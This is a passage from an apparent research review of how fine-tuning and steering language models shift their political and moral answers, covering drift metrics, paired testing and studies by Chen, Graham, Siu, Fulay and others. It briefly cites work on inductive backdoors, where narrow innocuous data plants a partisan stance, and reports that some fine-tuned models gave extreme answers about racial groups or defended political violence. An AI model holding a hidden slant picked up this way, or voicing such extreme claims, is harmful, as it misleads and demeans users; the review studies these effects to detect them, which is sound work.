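Squaring removes the signs and gives large changes extra weight. For the immigration and tax items, with signed changes of +0.1 and −0.1, the root-mean-square change is 0.1. If one item had moved by 0.2 and the other not at all, the average movement would still be 0.1, but the root-mean-square change would be 0.14. This makes it useful for a developer who worries more about a few large shifts than about many small ones.

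However, Siu and colleagues apply the formula to the scores of whole benchmarks. Their political score is the percentage of cases in which the model agrees with the left-leaning statement in a TwinViews pair. If the model moves left on some pairs and right on others, these shifts can cancel out in the percentage before any squaring. Applying the formula to individual items would show both shifts.

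They also measure side effects as changes in raw percentage points. For success on the target, they divide the improvement by the largest possible improvement. Doing the same for side effects would make a rise from 99% to 100% count as much as a rise from 0% to 100%.

### Why closeness to people can mislead

A researcher might instead calculate OpinionQA's agreement score before and after the edit, though this score can miss drift altogether. Santurkar and colleagues call the score representativeness. It is the average of 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is now the distance between the model's answers and those of the public or one group.

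Suppose every liberal answers 2, every moderate 3 and every conservative 4 on both the immigration item and the tax item. Before the edit, the model answers 2 on immigration and 4 on taxes. Afterwards, it answers 4 on immigration and 2 on taxes. Each answer has moved half the length of the scale, from the liberal position to the conservative one on immigration and in the opposite direction on taxes. Yet the model's representativeness is 0.75 for all three groups, both before and after the edit.

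In general, representativeness cannot change by more than the average item movement. If the score changes, some answers must have moved, but answers can also move without changing the score. Real models can be almost equally close to groups that disagree with each other. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's davinci model scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones.

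Even a change in representativeness may have little to do with the content of opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models US census questions and averaged the answers over different orders of the options. The models' answers tended to be spread almost evenly across the options. On both the census questions and opinion surveys, models consistently seemed closest to the groups with the most evenly spread answers. An edit that only made a model's answers more evenly spread could therefore appear to bring it closer to those groups.

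### Why to pair items and report by topic

Comparing two overall averages loses information about individual items. In the two-item example, the average answer is 3.0 both before and after the edit. Comparing each item's answers from before and after the edit, prior to any averaging, shows that both items changed.

Pairing also makes a real shift easier to distinguish from chance. Items differ greatly from one another, since a model may strongly favour one policy and strongly oppose the next, and this spread makes an overall average uncertain. Subtracting each item's earlier score from its later one removes much of the spread. Miller gives the variance of the average difference as

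(Var(before) + Var(after) − 2 Cov(before, after)) / n

The covariance, Cov, is large when items that score high before the edit also score high afterwards. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by half. The correlation between an edited model's scores and the original's is probably much higher than that, so pairing should usually reduce the variance further.

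*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for a programming test with 164 questions. A researcher comparing two models' separate averages would need a gap of about 11 percentage points to rule out chance by the usual standard. Comparing the models' answers question by question reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

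Wang separates the error that comes from a model varying its answers from the error that comes from the choice of questions. A developer who only wants to know whether the answers to these particular items changed can ignore the second kind. Any broader claim about the model's opinions on immigration has to account for it, because another set of immigration questions might have given a different result.

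Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. OpinionQA has many related items, such as those split from Pew's lists. Miller found that accounting for such groups of questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

Reporting results by topic helps prevent opposite shifts on different topics from cancelling out in an overall score. In a preliminary test, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour in a model trained on harmful medical advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 percentage points, which could have been chance, but the score for declining extra resources and influence fell by about 18 points. Opinions can also vary this much by topic. Santurkar and colleagues found that two OpenAI models generally answered most like liberals but were closer to conservatives on religion. If an edit moved such a model left on religion and right on the economy,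 a single score could miss both changes.

These numbers mean little until the researcher compares them with repeat runs of the unedited model and with a harmless edit of similar size. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared Political Compass results across languages and found that the shifts between languages had standard deviations of up to 1.09 points over four runs. A harmless edit can also have a large effect. After Kaplan trained a Llama model on sound medical advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the original model's.

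## How far do opinions move when a model is fine-tuned on narrow material?

Fine-tuning a model on a small amount of material about one subject often changes its answers to political questions about other subjects. The change can be large, but it doesn't always follow the slant of the material. Some of it can come from fine-tuning on any text at all.

### From one political topic to others

In an early experiment, Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, trained models on slanted answers about one topic and tested them on others. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to expand OpinionQA questions on six topics (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science) to about 1,000 per topic. GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, without naming a political side. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5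 and the smaller Llama-2-7B on one side's answers about a single topic, after removing any training questions that touched on the other five.

GPT-4 labelled each free-text answer from the trained models as left, neutral or right. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning answers, so it runs from −1 to +1. Before training, 87% of GPT-3.5's answers on the economy leaned left and 9% leaned right. After training on right-leaning answers about race, those figures were 5% and 89%. The score rose from −0.78 to +0.84, about four-fifths of the scale.

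The test prompt probably exaggerates the effect. It called for an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology", which encouraged even a model with a slight leaning to take one side, so a small change in that leaning could reverse most of its answers. The shift would probably be smaller if the same model were simply asked about taxes.

Llama-2's opinions generally moved less, and sometimes moved against the slant of the training data. After the model was fine-tuned on right-leaning material about immigration, the share of its answers on guns that leaned right fell from 46% to 27%, while the share that leaned left stayed at 52%.

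Small amounts of slanted data were sometimes enough to shift a model's opinions. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender pushed Llama-2 almost to the left-hand end of the scale on the economy and race, although a hundred right-leaning ones had almost no effect on immigration. Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 slanted answers into 52,000 general-purpose examples, and that 2% still shifted the model. However, the general-purpose examples alone also moved it to the left, so the mixture's effect should be measured against a model trained only on those examples.

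GPT-4 had both written the training answers and judged the results, so it might only have been detecting its own partisan phrasing. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the trained models on the Political Compass propositions and used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from a different company, as the judge. The Compass was also a fairer test than OpinionQA would have been, because the training questions were derived from OpinionQA. All 24 trained models moved in the intended direction. The rightward shifts were between 0.63 and 0.89 for GPT-3.5 but only between 0.03 and 0.34 for Llama-2.

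### Neurons that several topics share

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, examined the neurons of four open models to find out why training on race changes answers about taxes. Using Chen and colleagues' data, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of each model on each of the six topics. They then gave both copies the same text and scored each neuron, a single unit in the network. The score was the root-mean-square difference between the neuron's activations in the two copies, taken over every fragment of the answers. For each topic, they kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. About 4.35% of all neurons were in this group for all six topics, and they called these general political neurons. They called the remaining 0.65% for each topic topic-specific.

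The two percentages add up to 5% because of the cut-off, so they don't estimate how much of a model deals with politics. The overlap is more informative. About 87% of the neurons that qualified on any one topic also qualified on the other five. But the score doesn't adjust for some neurons being more active than others on any text, so a very active neuron might qualify on every topic for that reason alone.

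Zhang and colleagues found better evidence that the general neurons, which are shared across topics, matter. In a further experiment, they copied these neurons' activations from a model trained to lean right into the original model while it was generating answers, and its answers shifted to the political right across the topics. When they copied only the activations of neurons specific to one topic, the answers changed mainly on that topic.

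They then repeated the right-leaning training with the general neurons frozen, so training could not change them. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training on crime had shifted opinions on the other five topics by 0.85 (root mean square, on a scale from −1 to +1). Freezing the general neurons reduced this shift to 0.43, while freezing randomly chosen neurons gave 0.91, so the choice of neurons mattered. For training on science, freezing the general neurons reduced the shift only from 0.55 to 0.51.

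Zhang and colleagues put the average reduction at about 20%. In three of the four models, this corresponds to a fall of about 0.2 points on the scale. Measured against the original movement, the reduction was 33% to 40%. Most of the movement therefore remained after the freezing, so other parts of the network must also contribute to it. The absolute sizes also warrant caution, because the test prompts again asked for a slanted answer and the judge could not label an answer neutral.

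### Measured answers about economics, music and work

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on material that could plausibly end up in a commercial training set. Each of their datasets contained 50 to 200 questions and answers, all of which passed moderation. The answers were also factually defensible, except in one deliberately pseudoscientific dataset on food safety.

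The main datasets contain right-coded, left-coded or balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. On what a government should tax, for example, the right-coded answer favours consumption, the left-coded answer favours capital and wealth, and the balanced answer sets out the trade-offs. All three use dry academic prose, and Graham and colleagues checked that they covered no other topic. Their other datasets include chat about musical taste, practical finance advice, and advice from a human-resources consultant who tends to trace workplace problems to the system rather than the individual.

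After training, the models gave free-text answers to questions in ten categories far from the training material, such as criminal justice, health and history before 1900. GPT-4.1 itself scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and Graham and colleagues subtracted the original model's score. The mean shift was −0.19 after training on right-coded economics and +0.17 after training on left-coded economics, and all ten categories moved in the expected direction both times. With the right-coded data, criminal justice moved most (−0.32) and cultural taste least (−0.13).

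The more practical sets had nearly as much effect. Sixty-two answers about topics like pricing and portfolios produced shifts of −0.14 or +0.13, depending on their slant. Fifty answers from the human-resources consultant produced a shift of +0.15, and a company could easily train a model on such advice without thinking of it as political. Graham and colleagues also rewrote the right-coded economics answers in the style of a friendly assistant, keeping the content, and the shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11.

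The table lists these shifts alongside results from two tests that need no judge: a forced choice between a left-coded and a right-coded option, and a partisan score from OpinionQA. The judged shifts for balanced economics and music are averages of the ten category figures.

| Training data | Examples | Judged shift (minus = right) | Left-coded options chosen | OpinionQA partisan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
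| None (original GPT-4.1) | – | 0 | Not reported | +0.05 |
| Right-coded economics | 200 | −0.19 | 23% | +0.01 |
| Left-coded economics | 200 | +0.17 | 84% | +0.07 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | −0.05 | 60% | +0.03 |
| Right-coded finance advice | 62 | −0.14 | 31% | Not reported |
| Left-coded finance advice | 62 | +0.13 | 78% | Not reported |
| Right-coded music | 100 | −0.22 | Not reported | −0.06 |
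| Left-coded music | 100 | +0.15 | Not reported | +0.08 |
| Human-resources advice | 50 | +0.15 | Not reported | Not reported |

Even training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. Graham and colleagues infer that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications compared with the model's starting point. Another possibility is that the model learned to be balanced. On economics questions left out of the training set, the original model scored 0.54, a little left of centre, and the balanced version scored 0.50, the midpoint.

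As a negative control, Graham and colleagues asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. These answers barely moved on the political scale, which is good evidence that the judge wasn't scoring just any change of style as political. Fine-tuning still changed the answers in another way. Graham and colleagues also scored the food-safety models' answers to the same questions from scientific (0) to credulous (1). Training on accurate, scientific answers lowered the score by 0.27, and training on the same facts in the voice of a wellness magazine raised it by 0.27.

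Some individual answers were also more alarming than the averages suggest. Graham and colleagues asked each model eight open questions, mostly "What do you think about" followed by the name of a group of people, and took 20 answers to each. A judge rated none of the answers from the original model or the balanced models extreme, compared with 28% for the model trained on right-coded economics, 51% for the one trained on right-coded music and 69% for the one trained on pseudoscientific food advice. Some of the extreme answers treated inherited differences between racial groups as established fact. With more leading questions, the model trained on left-coded economics sometimes defended political violence.

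A standard capability test would have missed nearly all of this opinion drift. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model except the one fine-tuned on pseudoscience scored within one percentage point of the original.

### How well the result holds up

Graham and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could produce the same shifts. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five examples from a training set, told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on every topic, and repeated this with five different draws of examples. On new economics questions, the right-coded prompt moved the model by −0.21, close to the −0.26 from fine-tuning. Across the ten other categories, the prompt moved the model by about −0.01 on average, compared with −0.21 in the matching fine-tuning run. On criminal justice, the prompt moved the model slightly to the left.

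The left-coded prompt did much better, with an average of +0.15 against +0.21. Graham and colleagues suggest that developers use such prompts as an easy way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model. Their figures support this for the left-coded data, but a developer who previewed the right-coded data would have seen almost no sign of the shift.

The forced-choice test had 159 questions, and each model replied only with the letter of its chosen option. The model trained on right-coded economics picked the left-coded option 23% of the time, and the one trained on left-coded economics picked it 84% of the time. Because the models answered only with letters, a politically biased judge can't explain this 61-point gap. The test can't show how far each model moved from its starting point, though, because there is no figure for the original GPT-4.1.

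Some of the shift may come from associations between words rather than from anything like a political outlook. Graham and colleagues also asked about literal directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose right 44.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% after fine-tuning on right-coded economics and 36.1% after fine-tuning on left-coded economics.

On OpinionQA, the movement looks much smaller. The partisan score here is the model's similarity to Democrats minus its similarity to Republicans. It fell from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-coded economics and rose to +0.07 after left-coded economics. These numbers are not on the same scale as the judged shifts, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpinionQA found only a fifth of the effect. Similarity depends on the Wasserstein distance, and the difference between two such distances can never exceed the distance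 between the two groups themselves:

|W(model, Democrats) − W(model, Republicans)| ≤ W(Democrats, Republicans)

The two parties' supporters give overlapping answers to most questions, so even a model that answered exactly like Republicans would score nowhere near −1.

The partisan scores varied by topic. On Pew's 2020 questions about guns, the left-coded economics model scored +0.21 and the right-coded one scored −0.03. On Pew's questions about race in America, they scored 0.00 and +0.01. Yet the right-coded model was the one that gave extreme answers about racial groups when asked an open question, so a developer relying on the partisan score for the race questions would have had no warning of them.

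Graham and colleagues repeated the experiments on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, and found smaller shifts to the right (−0.04) and left (+0.09). But balanced economics data moved Gemma further right (−0.06) than the right-coded data did, and plain scientific advice about food safety moved it almost as far (−0.03). The judge's scores therefore provide no evidence that the right-coded content itself had an effect. In the forced-choice test, however, the right-coded data had a larger effect than the balanced data. Gemma originally picked the left-coded option 39% of the time, and this fell to 32% after the balanced data and 21% after the right-coded data.

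Mixing in ordinary material only partly reduced the opinion shifts. When Graham and colleagues combined the economics sets with an equal number of neutral examples about programming and everyday tasks, the rightward shift in GPT-4.1 nearly disappeared (−0.02), but about half of the leftward shift remained (+0.10). They suggest that the original model's left lean made the rightward shift easier to dilute.

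### When the training text has no politics in it

Terry trained models on the names of sports teams, with no slanted answers in the training data, but their ratings on political questions still changed. Before training, the model put more than 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine political questions. Afterwards, the probability was spread over several ratings. Both the Southern and the coastal versions rated gun rights higher than the original model did, a conservative shift, and also rated abortion higher, a liberal shift.

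Terry then asked the models to explain some of their more unusual ratings. Asked about its rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it had meant 9, and once called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal model explained a rating on abortion with a remark about taco ingredients. Terry thinks much of the wider spread may just be incoherence. Any measure of item movement would still register that incoherence as a large change.

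Narrow training data without political content can also shift a model's opinions in a clear direction. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a model fine-tuned to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Those foods are all associated with one country, whereas a list of Southern teams apparently has no particular political association for a model, even if it does for some people.

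In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared political and neutral training text more systematically. They fine-tuned four small open models on four kinds of task, using one political and one neutral dataset for each task. For classification, for example, the models learned to label either news articles by political leaning or film reviews as positive or negative. For question answering, they learned from either political questions or mathematics problems. Kamal and colleagues then gave the original and fine-tuned models the Political Compass Test with ten prompts and several settings, producing 2,693 completed tests.

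Fine-tuning on neutral text changed the scores about as often as fine-tuning on political text. Across four models, four tasks and two axes, Kamal and colleagues counted statistically significant shifts in 26 of 32 comparisons for the neutral text and 24 of 32 for the political text. They found the same general pattern on the 8 Values test. They point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and question whether these tests measure political bias in language models at all.

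This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a shift on the Compass as a change in political opinion. But although the two kinds of text changed the scores equally often, the sizes of the changes differed. On the economic axis, Mistral, one of the four models, moved 0.4 points after film reviews and 3.3 after political news. With summarising tasks the order was reversed, with a move of 4.3 points after scientific papers and 2.4 after news. The content of the text, or something else about it such as length or format, evidently made a difference, but the datasets differ in too many ways to tell which.

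If fine-tuning a model to summarise scientific papers can move it by more than a fifth of the economic axis, the score must reflect something besides political content. Perhaps the model becomes more likely to agree, or worse at following the test's instructions. Some of the fine-tuned models could not answer every proposition, and Kamal and colleagues had to discard those tests.

Graham and colleagues' paired training sets are a better way to separate the effect of content from the effect of fine-tuning. The left-coded and right-coded economics sets have the same questions and a similar style, so a general side effect of fine-tuning should push both models the same way. If L is the shift after left-coded training and R the shift after right-coded training, then

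common part = (L + R)/2  content part = (L − R)/2

For GPT-4.1, L is +0.17 and R is −0.19, so the common part is −0.01 and the content part is 0.18. For Gemma, L is +0.09 and R is −0.04, so the two parts are about 0.02 and 0.06. The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally slanted, and the result for balanced economics casts some doubt on that. Even so, content seems to explain most of the shift in GPT-4.1, whereas nearly all of the shift in Terry's models, which moved together, was common.

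### From slanted answers to an edited trait

Nearly all of these experiments fine-tuned models on sample answers. In the experiments with the clearest political shifts, those answers expressed a position or reflected a recognisable outlook. None of the experiments was designed to change a general trait such as agreeableness. Graham and colleagues' confidence intervals account for variation between test questions, but not between repeated training runs of the same model on the same data.

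In human writing, a preference for low taxes often appears alongside particular views on crime and the environment. A model that learns to argue for low taxes can therefore pick up those other views too. Graham and colleagues suggest this when they describe the model as inferring an identity from its training data. Agreeableness is a much weaker clue to political views, since its correlations with people's political opinions are close to zero. Fine-tuning on slanted economics answers therefore probably causes a larger left–right shift than an agreeableness edit of the same size would.

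The type of training text also seems to matter. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared training on liberal and conservative conversations with training on factual-looking documents about subjects such as factory farming. The conversations had less effect on questions further from the training topic, but they still changed the model's behaviour on a test of gender bias. The documents changed only its attitude to closely related questions. Data for an agreeableness edit would almost certainly consist of conversations, so the edit may also affect answers to more distant questions.

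Fine-tuning on food-safety answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine is closer to a trait edit, because the answers kept the facts and changed only the style. After this training, GPT-4.1 became much more credulous about health, by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, and pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions. Its political score changed by only 0.04 on questions designed to draw out far-right views. Graham and colleagues tested Gemma on a broader range of political questions after the same training and found a shift of +0.01, which could have been chance. A change of style can apparently alter the beliefs associated with that style without moving the model's average political lean.

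Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 150 answers about music in the voice of a snobbish admirer of the classics. The model's opinions moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) and left on the environment (+0.08) and non-Western politics (+0.10), but the average shift across the ten categories was only −0.03. Training on an agreeable voice could plausibly produce similarly mixed shifts, such as more sympathy for refugees and more deference to the police. A developer who checked only the overall lean would see very little of this change.

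## Do political and moral answers move when a trait or value is edited?

Political and moral answers often move, though not always in a direction that the edit would explain. Researchers have edited models to invent fewer facts, favor true statements or give more weight to loyalty, and then tested their political or moral answers. None of these edits targeted agreeableness, so the results show only what could happen to the agreeable model.

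### Steering against invented facts

Siu and colleagues steered three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to stick to the facts, a goal with no obvious bearing on politics. They then checked how often the models chose the left-leaning statement in TwinViews pairs.

They steered separately against two kinds of hallucination. In one, the model departs from the text it was given, for instance by answering a question that a passage leaves open. In the other, it makes claims that neither the prompt nor its training data supports. Steering against the first kind caused large political shifts in two of the models, moving Gemma left and Llama right. The largest shifts from hallucination steering were 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Both models hallucinated less, so the edit had worked.

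The two models moved in opposite directions, which is good evidence of drift. If keeping to the given text favoured one side of politics, the same edit should have pushed both models towards that side.

The steering method matters too. Siu and colleagues compared five methods. Two take the average difference between activations for good and bad examples and remove that direction from the model. A third adds an average difference, but only after the user's instruction. The other two add the direction along which the activations vary most, one at a single layer and the other across several. No method was best for every target. When the researchers steered Llama against unsupported claims, one method also made it more faithful to the text in the prompt, while another made it less faithful.

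Some of the political movement came from steering the models too strongly. In their standard setup, Siu and colleagues limited general disruption with a filter that compared the steered and original models' probabilities for the next fragment of text when given ordinary instructions. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, and rejected any combination of layer and steering strength that averaged above 0.1. Without the filter, steering reduced hallucination more, but it often more than doubled the overall side effects, and the political swings were largest.

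Steering can also be limited to prompts that resemble the ones the edit was for. In tests, this usually gave the best results on hallucination with little extra disruption, but Llama still became much more biased against social groups and did worse on moral dilemmas.

Reasoning scores moved by less than 2% on average, whatever the target of the steering, so capability tests would again have given little warning.

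### Training for truthfulness

An older experiment found a more consistent political direction. In 2024, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models for truthfulness, and these favoured left-leaning TwinViews statements in 11 of 12 cases. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on each of four collections of true and false statements. Three were existing datasets on science, facts from Wikipedia and common misconceptions, and the fourth had 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by language models. The larger models usually leaned further left.

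Political content in the training data could have explained the lean. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords and labelled the matches by hand. About 2% of the examples on misconceptions touched on politics, as did less than 1% of the other examples. GPT-3.5 also found very little political content in 1,000 examples from each dataset. The researchers left the political examples out of training, so openly political content is unlikely to explain the lean.

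Style could also explain the left-leaning scores. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to text with that word, and so score left-leaning statements higher. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that used only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean after training on the statements written by language models, so style may well explain the result for that dataset. With the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to that of the full models.

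The results by topic give only limited support to the idea that left-leaning statements scored higher because they were more accurate. When the overall lean is combined with the adjustment for each topic, left-leaning statements had an advantage of about 0.07 reward points on climate change, where scientific evidence bears heavily on the dispute, but 0.23 on labour unions. Right-leaning statements had an advantage of about 0.15 on the death penalty. Differences in accuracy seem unlikely to explain this pattern.

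Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned about politicised topics in their original training, before anyone taught them to prefer true statements. They also acknowledge that a reward model may learn quirks of a dataset instead of truth, so the cause remains unresolved.

The experiment is also weaker evidence of drift than it may seem. The original Pythia models don't produce rewards, so Fulay and colleagues could measure a political lean but not a change from an earlier score. Three existing reward models, trained by other developers on general human preferences, also leaned left, so training for truthfulness is not the only way to get this result.

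### Values absorbed from general training data

A developer can also change a model's values unintentionally. Bhatia and colleagues followed four Llama and Qwen models through fine-tuning and then preference training. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and tracked the stance of the answers.

Fine-tuning had a large effect, and much of it came early. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of neutral answers it gave on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and had almost peaked after 9% of the training. The same model became 15 points more supportive of immigration after training on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by a language model. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions in general.

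The models had apparently picked up the stance of their training data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues link Alpaca's supportive stance to a known tendency of model-written training data to be overly agreeable. An agreeableness edit could have a similar effect if a developer's warm customer-service replies also tend to endorse whatever the customer proposes.

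The researchers then applied three forms of preference training, using two popular datasets, and concluded that the training changed the models' values little or not at all. But answers on some topics shifted noticeably. On climate change, for example, one form of training raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 percentage points and another by 20. These shifts may be small compared with the largest effects of fine-tuning, but a developer looking for drift would want to know about them.

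Common preference data may have a limited effect because the preferred and rejected replies mostly differ in length, tone or writing style, and seldom in the position they take. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it, and then marked the same side as preferred throughout.

The result depended on the training algorithm. When training favoured supportive replies, the smaller Llama model's support for immigration rose by 53 points under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It rose by 15 points under SimPO, a variant that stops widening the gap between the two replies once the preferred one is sufficiently more likely. It did not change under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a separate reward model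 and penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts.

This suggests that, before training an agreeableness edit, a developer could check whether the warm and curt replies in each pair take the same position on average. If they do, preference training should have little effect on the model's opinions. If the warm replies more often support immigration, the data also trains the model to support it.

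### Does steering one moral concern move the others?

The most direct evidence comes from the Norwegian study by Andersen and Dichas. In its main test, the other moral concerns moved at least as much as the target. Andersen and Dichas built a steering direction from a pair of contrasting sentences about loyalty and betrayal, and added five times that direction at layer 15 while the model answered the MFQ-30. Subtracting the direction instead should have pushed the model towards betrayal. They made two more directions the same way, one for care and fairness and one for loyalty, authority and purity.

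The table gives the results for Gemma 4, the model that had reproduced the human ordering of the foundations. Each foundation is scored from 6 to 36.

| Steering | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Towards care and fairness | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
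| Towards loyalty, authority and purity | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, less than it raised authority (8.4) and purity (5.9). It also lowered care and fairness by nearly 8 points each. Steering towards betrayal raised loyalty by 1.0 point instead of lowering it. Steering towards care and fairness lowered both of those scores and raised the other three.

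Much of this looks like a general flattening of the model's answers. High scores fell and low scores rose whether the researchers steered towards loyalty or betrayal. Taking half the difference between those two runs removes whatever they had in common:

directed effect = (score towards loyalty − score towards betrayal) / 2

This gives +2.4 for loyalty, +2.5 for authority and +2.2 for purity, and about −1.4 for both care and fairness. The direction had moral content of its own, but that content was no more specific to loyalty than to authority.

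The steering damaged the two Qwen3 models much more. Under loyalty steering, their scores on the five moral foundations ended up within 0.13 points of each other, so their answers barely differed between moral concerns. A researcher who saw only that the loyalty score had changed could easily mistake the damage for a change in values.

A different steering direction might have worked better. Andersen and Dichas used one pair of sentences, one layer, and a strength they had chosen on a different model. One sentence may also have sounded more positive than the other, in which case the direction would have included sentiment as well as loyalty.

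Yu and colleagues took more care with their steering directions. They built each one from about 200 short scenarios, tried every layer, and limited the steering to at most a fifth of the activations' normal size. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the MFQ-2 score for the steered foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to steering strength. On the 11 models they checked, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

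Yu and colleagues scored each steered model only on the moral foundation it was steered for. They found that steering for loyalty changes answers about loyalty, but they did not measure whether it also changes answers about authority.

Yu and colleagues' comparison of the moral foundations' internal representations suggests that editing one foundation might also shift others. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. In one Llama model, the distance between them was 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 between authority and purity. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups fairness with care. On this evidence, an edit for loyalty would probably affect authority as well, and would be less likely to affect purity. Purity did move in Gemma 4, but Yu and colleagues didn't test that model.

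They also tested whether steering the model along a moral direction, from authority towards care, changed its answers on other subjects. They measured this with a questionnaire about basic human values, such as concern for others and respect for tradition, and a single question asking the model to place its political views on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

Yu and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of each change. On the values questionnaire, 76% of the 84 results were in the predicted direction. Some scores are averages that include others, so these results are weaker evidence than 84 separate tests would be. On the political question, only 4 of 14 models became more liberal as predicted.

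Even the largest of those liberal shifts was small. The fitted slope was −0.683 per unit of steering strength, and the strongest steering was 0.2, so the predicted change was about −0.14 on a seven-point scale. Several instruction-tuned models hardly moved. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question gives a noisy result and that later training discourages models from stating a political identity. Questions about particular policies would avoid the second problem and better test whether a moral edit has political effects.

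### Assigning values by prompt

Prompts produce far larger political differences. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, assigned moral values to 12 models and then gave them the Political Compass Test. For each value, the prompt listed items from a moral questionnaire with answers that endorsed or rejected the value, and presented these answers as the model's own moral outlook. Such a prompt temporarily stands in for an edit but makes no lasting change to the model.

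The table gives the average gap between endorsing and rejecting each value. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis. The last column shows how much the models agreed on the direction of the shift, where 1 would mean they all moved the same way.

| Value | Economic gap | Social gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | 0.57 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | 0.61 |
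| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 | 0.63 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 | 0.87 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 | 0.58 |
| Utilitarianism | +2.35 | +1.95 | 0.75 |
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 | 0.36 |

Utilitarianism judges actions by the total good they do, and deontology judges them by duties and rules.

The pattern broadly matches the political differences between people who hold these values. The economic gap for Care covers more than a quarter of the axis, and the social gap for Authority covers about a third. But these gaps are between two opposite prompts, so they overstate how far a model would move from its ordinary answers. Language models already tend to lean left, so much of the gap for Care may come from the prompt that rejects it, and a developer is unlikely to train a model to reject compassion.

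Models may also be acting out a type of person. In another version of the prompt, Yuan and colleagues asked them to predict how someone else with the same moral answers would respond. The gaps were about the same or larger. For Authority, they were +2.84 and +7.53. When the model played a political strategist trying to attract such a voter, the social gap rose to +9.28.

The models seem to encode associations between moral values and political views, which can shape their answers when a prompt describes a person. An edit might draw on the same associations, as training on the political datasets in the previous section appears to have done. But Yu and colleagues' steering had a weak political effect, so the size of a prompt's effect may not predict the size of an edit's.

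### Why an edit can affect another concept

One proposed explanation is that concepts share directions inside the model. Suppose v is the direction for the target of a steering edit and u is the direction for some other concept, both with length 1. Because steering adds αv to the activations h, the amount of u in them changes by

u · (h + αv) − u · h = α(u · v) = α cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The cosine measures their overlap. If it is 0.4 and the steering strength is 5, the model also moves 2 units along u. If it is zero, the edit does not move the activations along u at all, and if it is negative, the edit pushes them the opposite way.

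This calculation covers only the steered layer. Later layers could amplify or remove the side effect, so researchers have to test whether overlap predicts the model's answers. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, from 2025, tested this with 28 pairs of opposites and found that side effects were proportional to the overlap. Earlier work had generally treated such effects as random.

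In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B with political personas. They used 33 scales, such as soft–hard, good–bad and liberal–conservative, and built a direction for each from pairs of opposite words. They steered the model along one scale and asked it to place 1,000 common words on another. For example, they might push the model towards "soft" and ask whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad".

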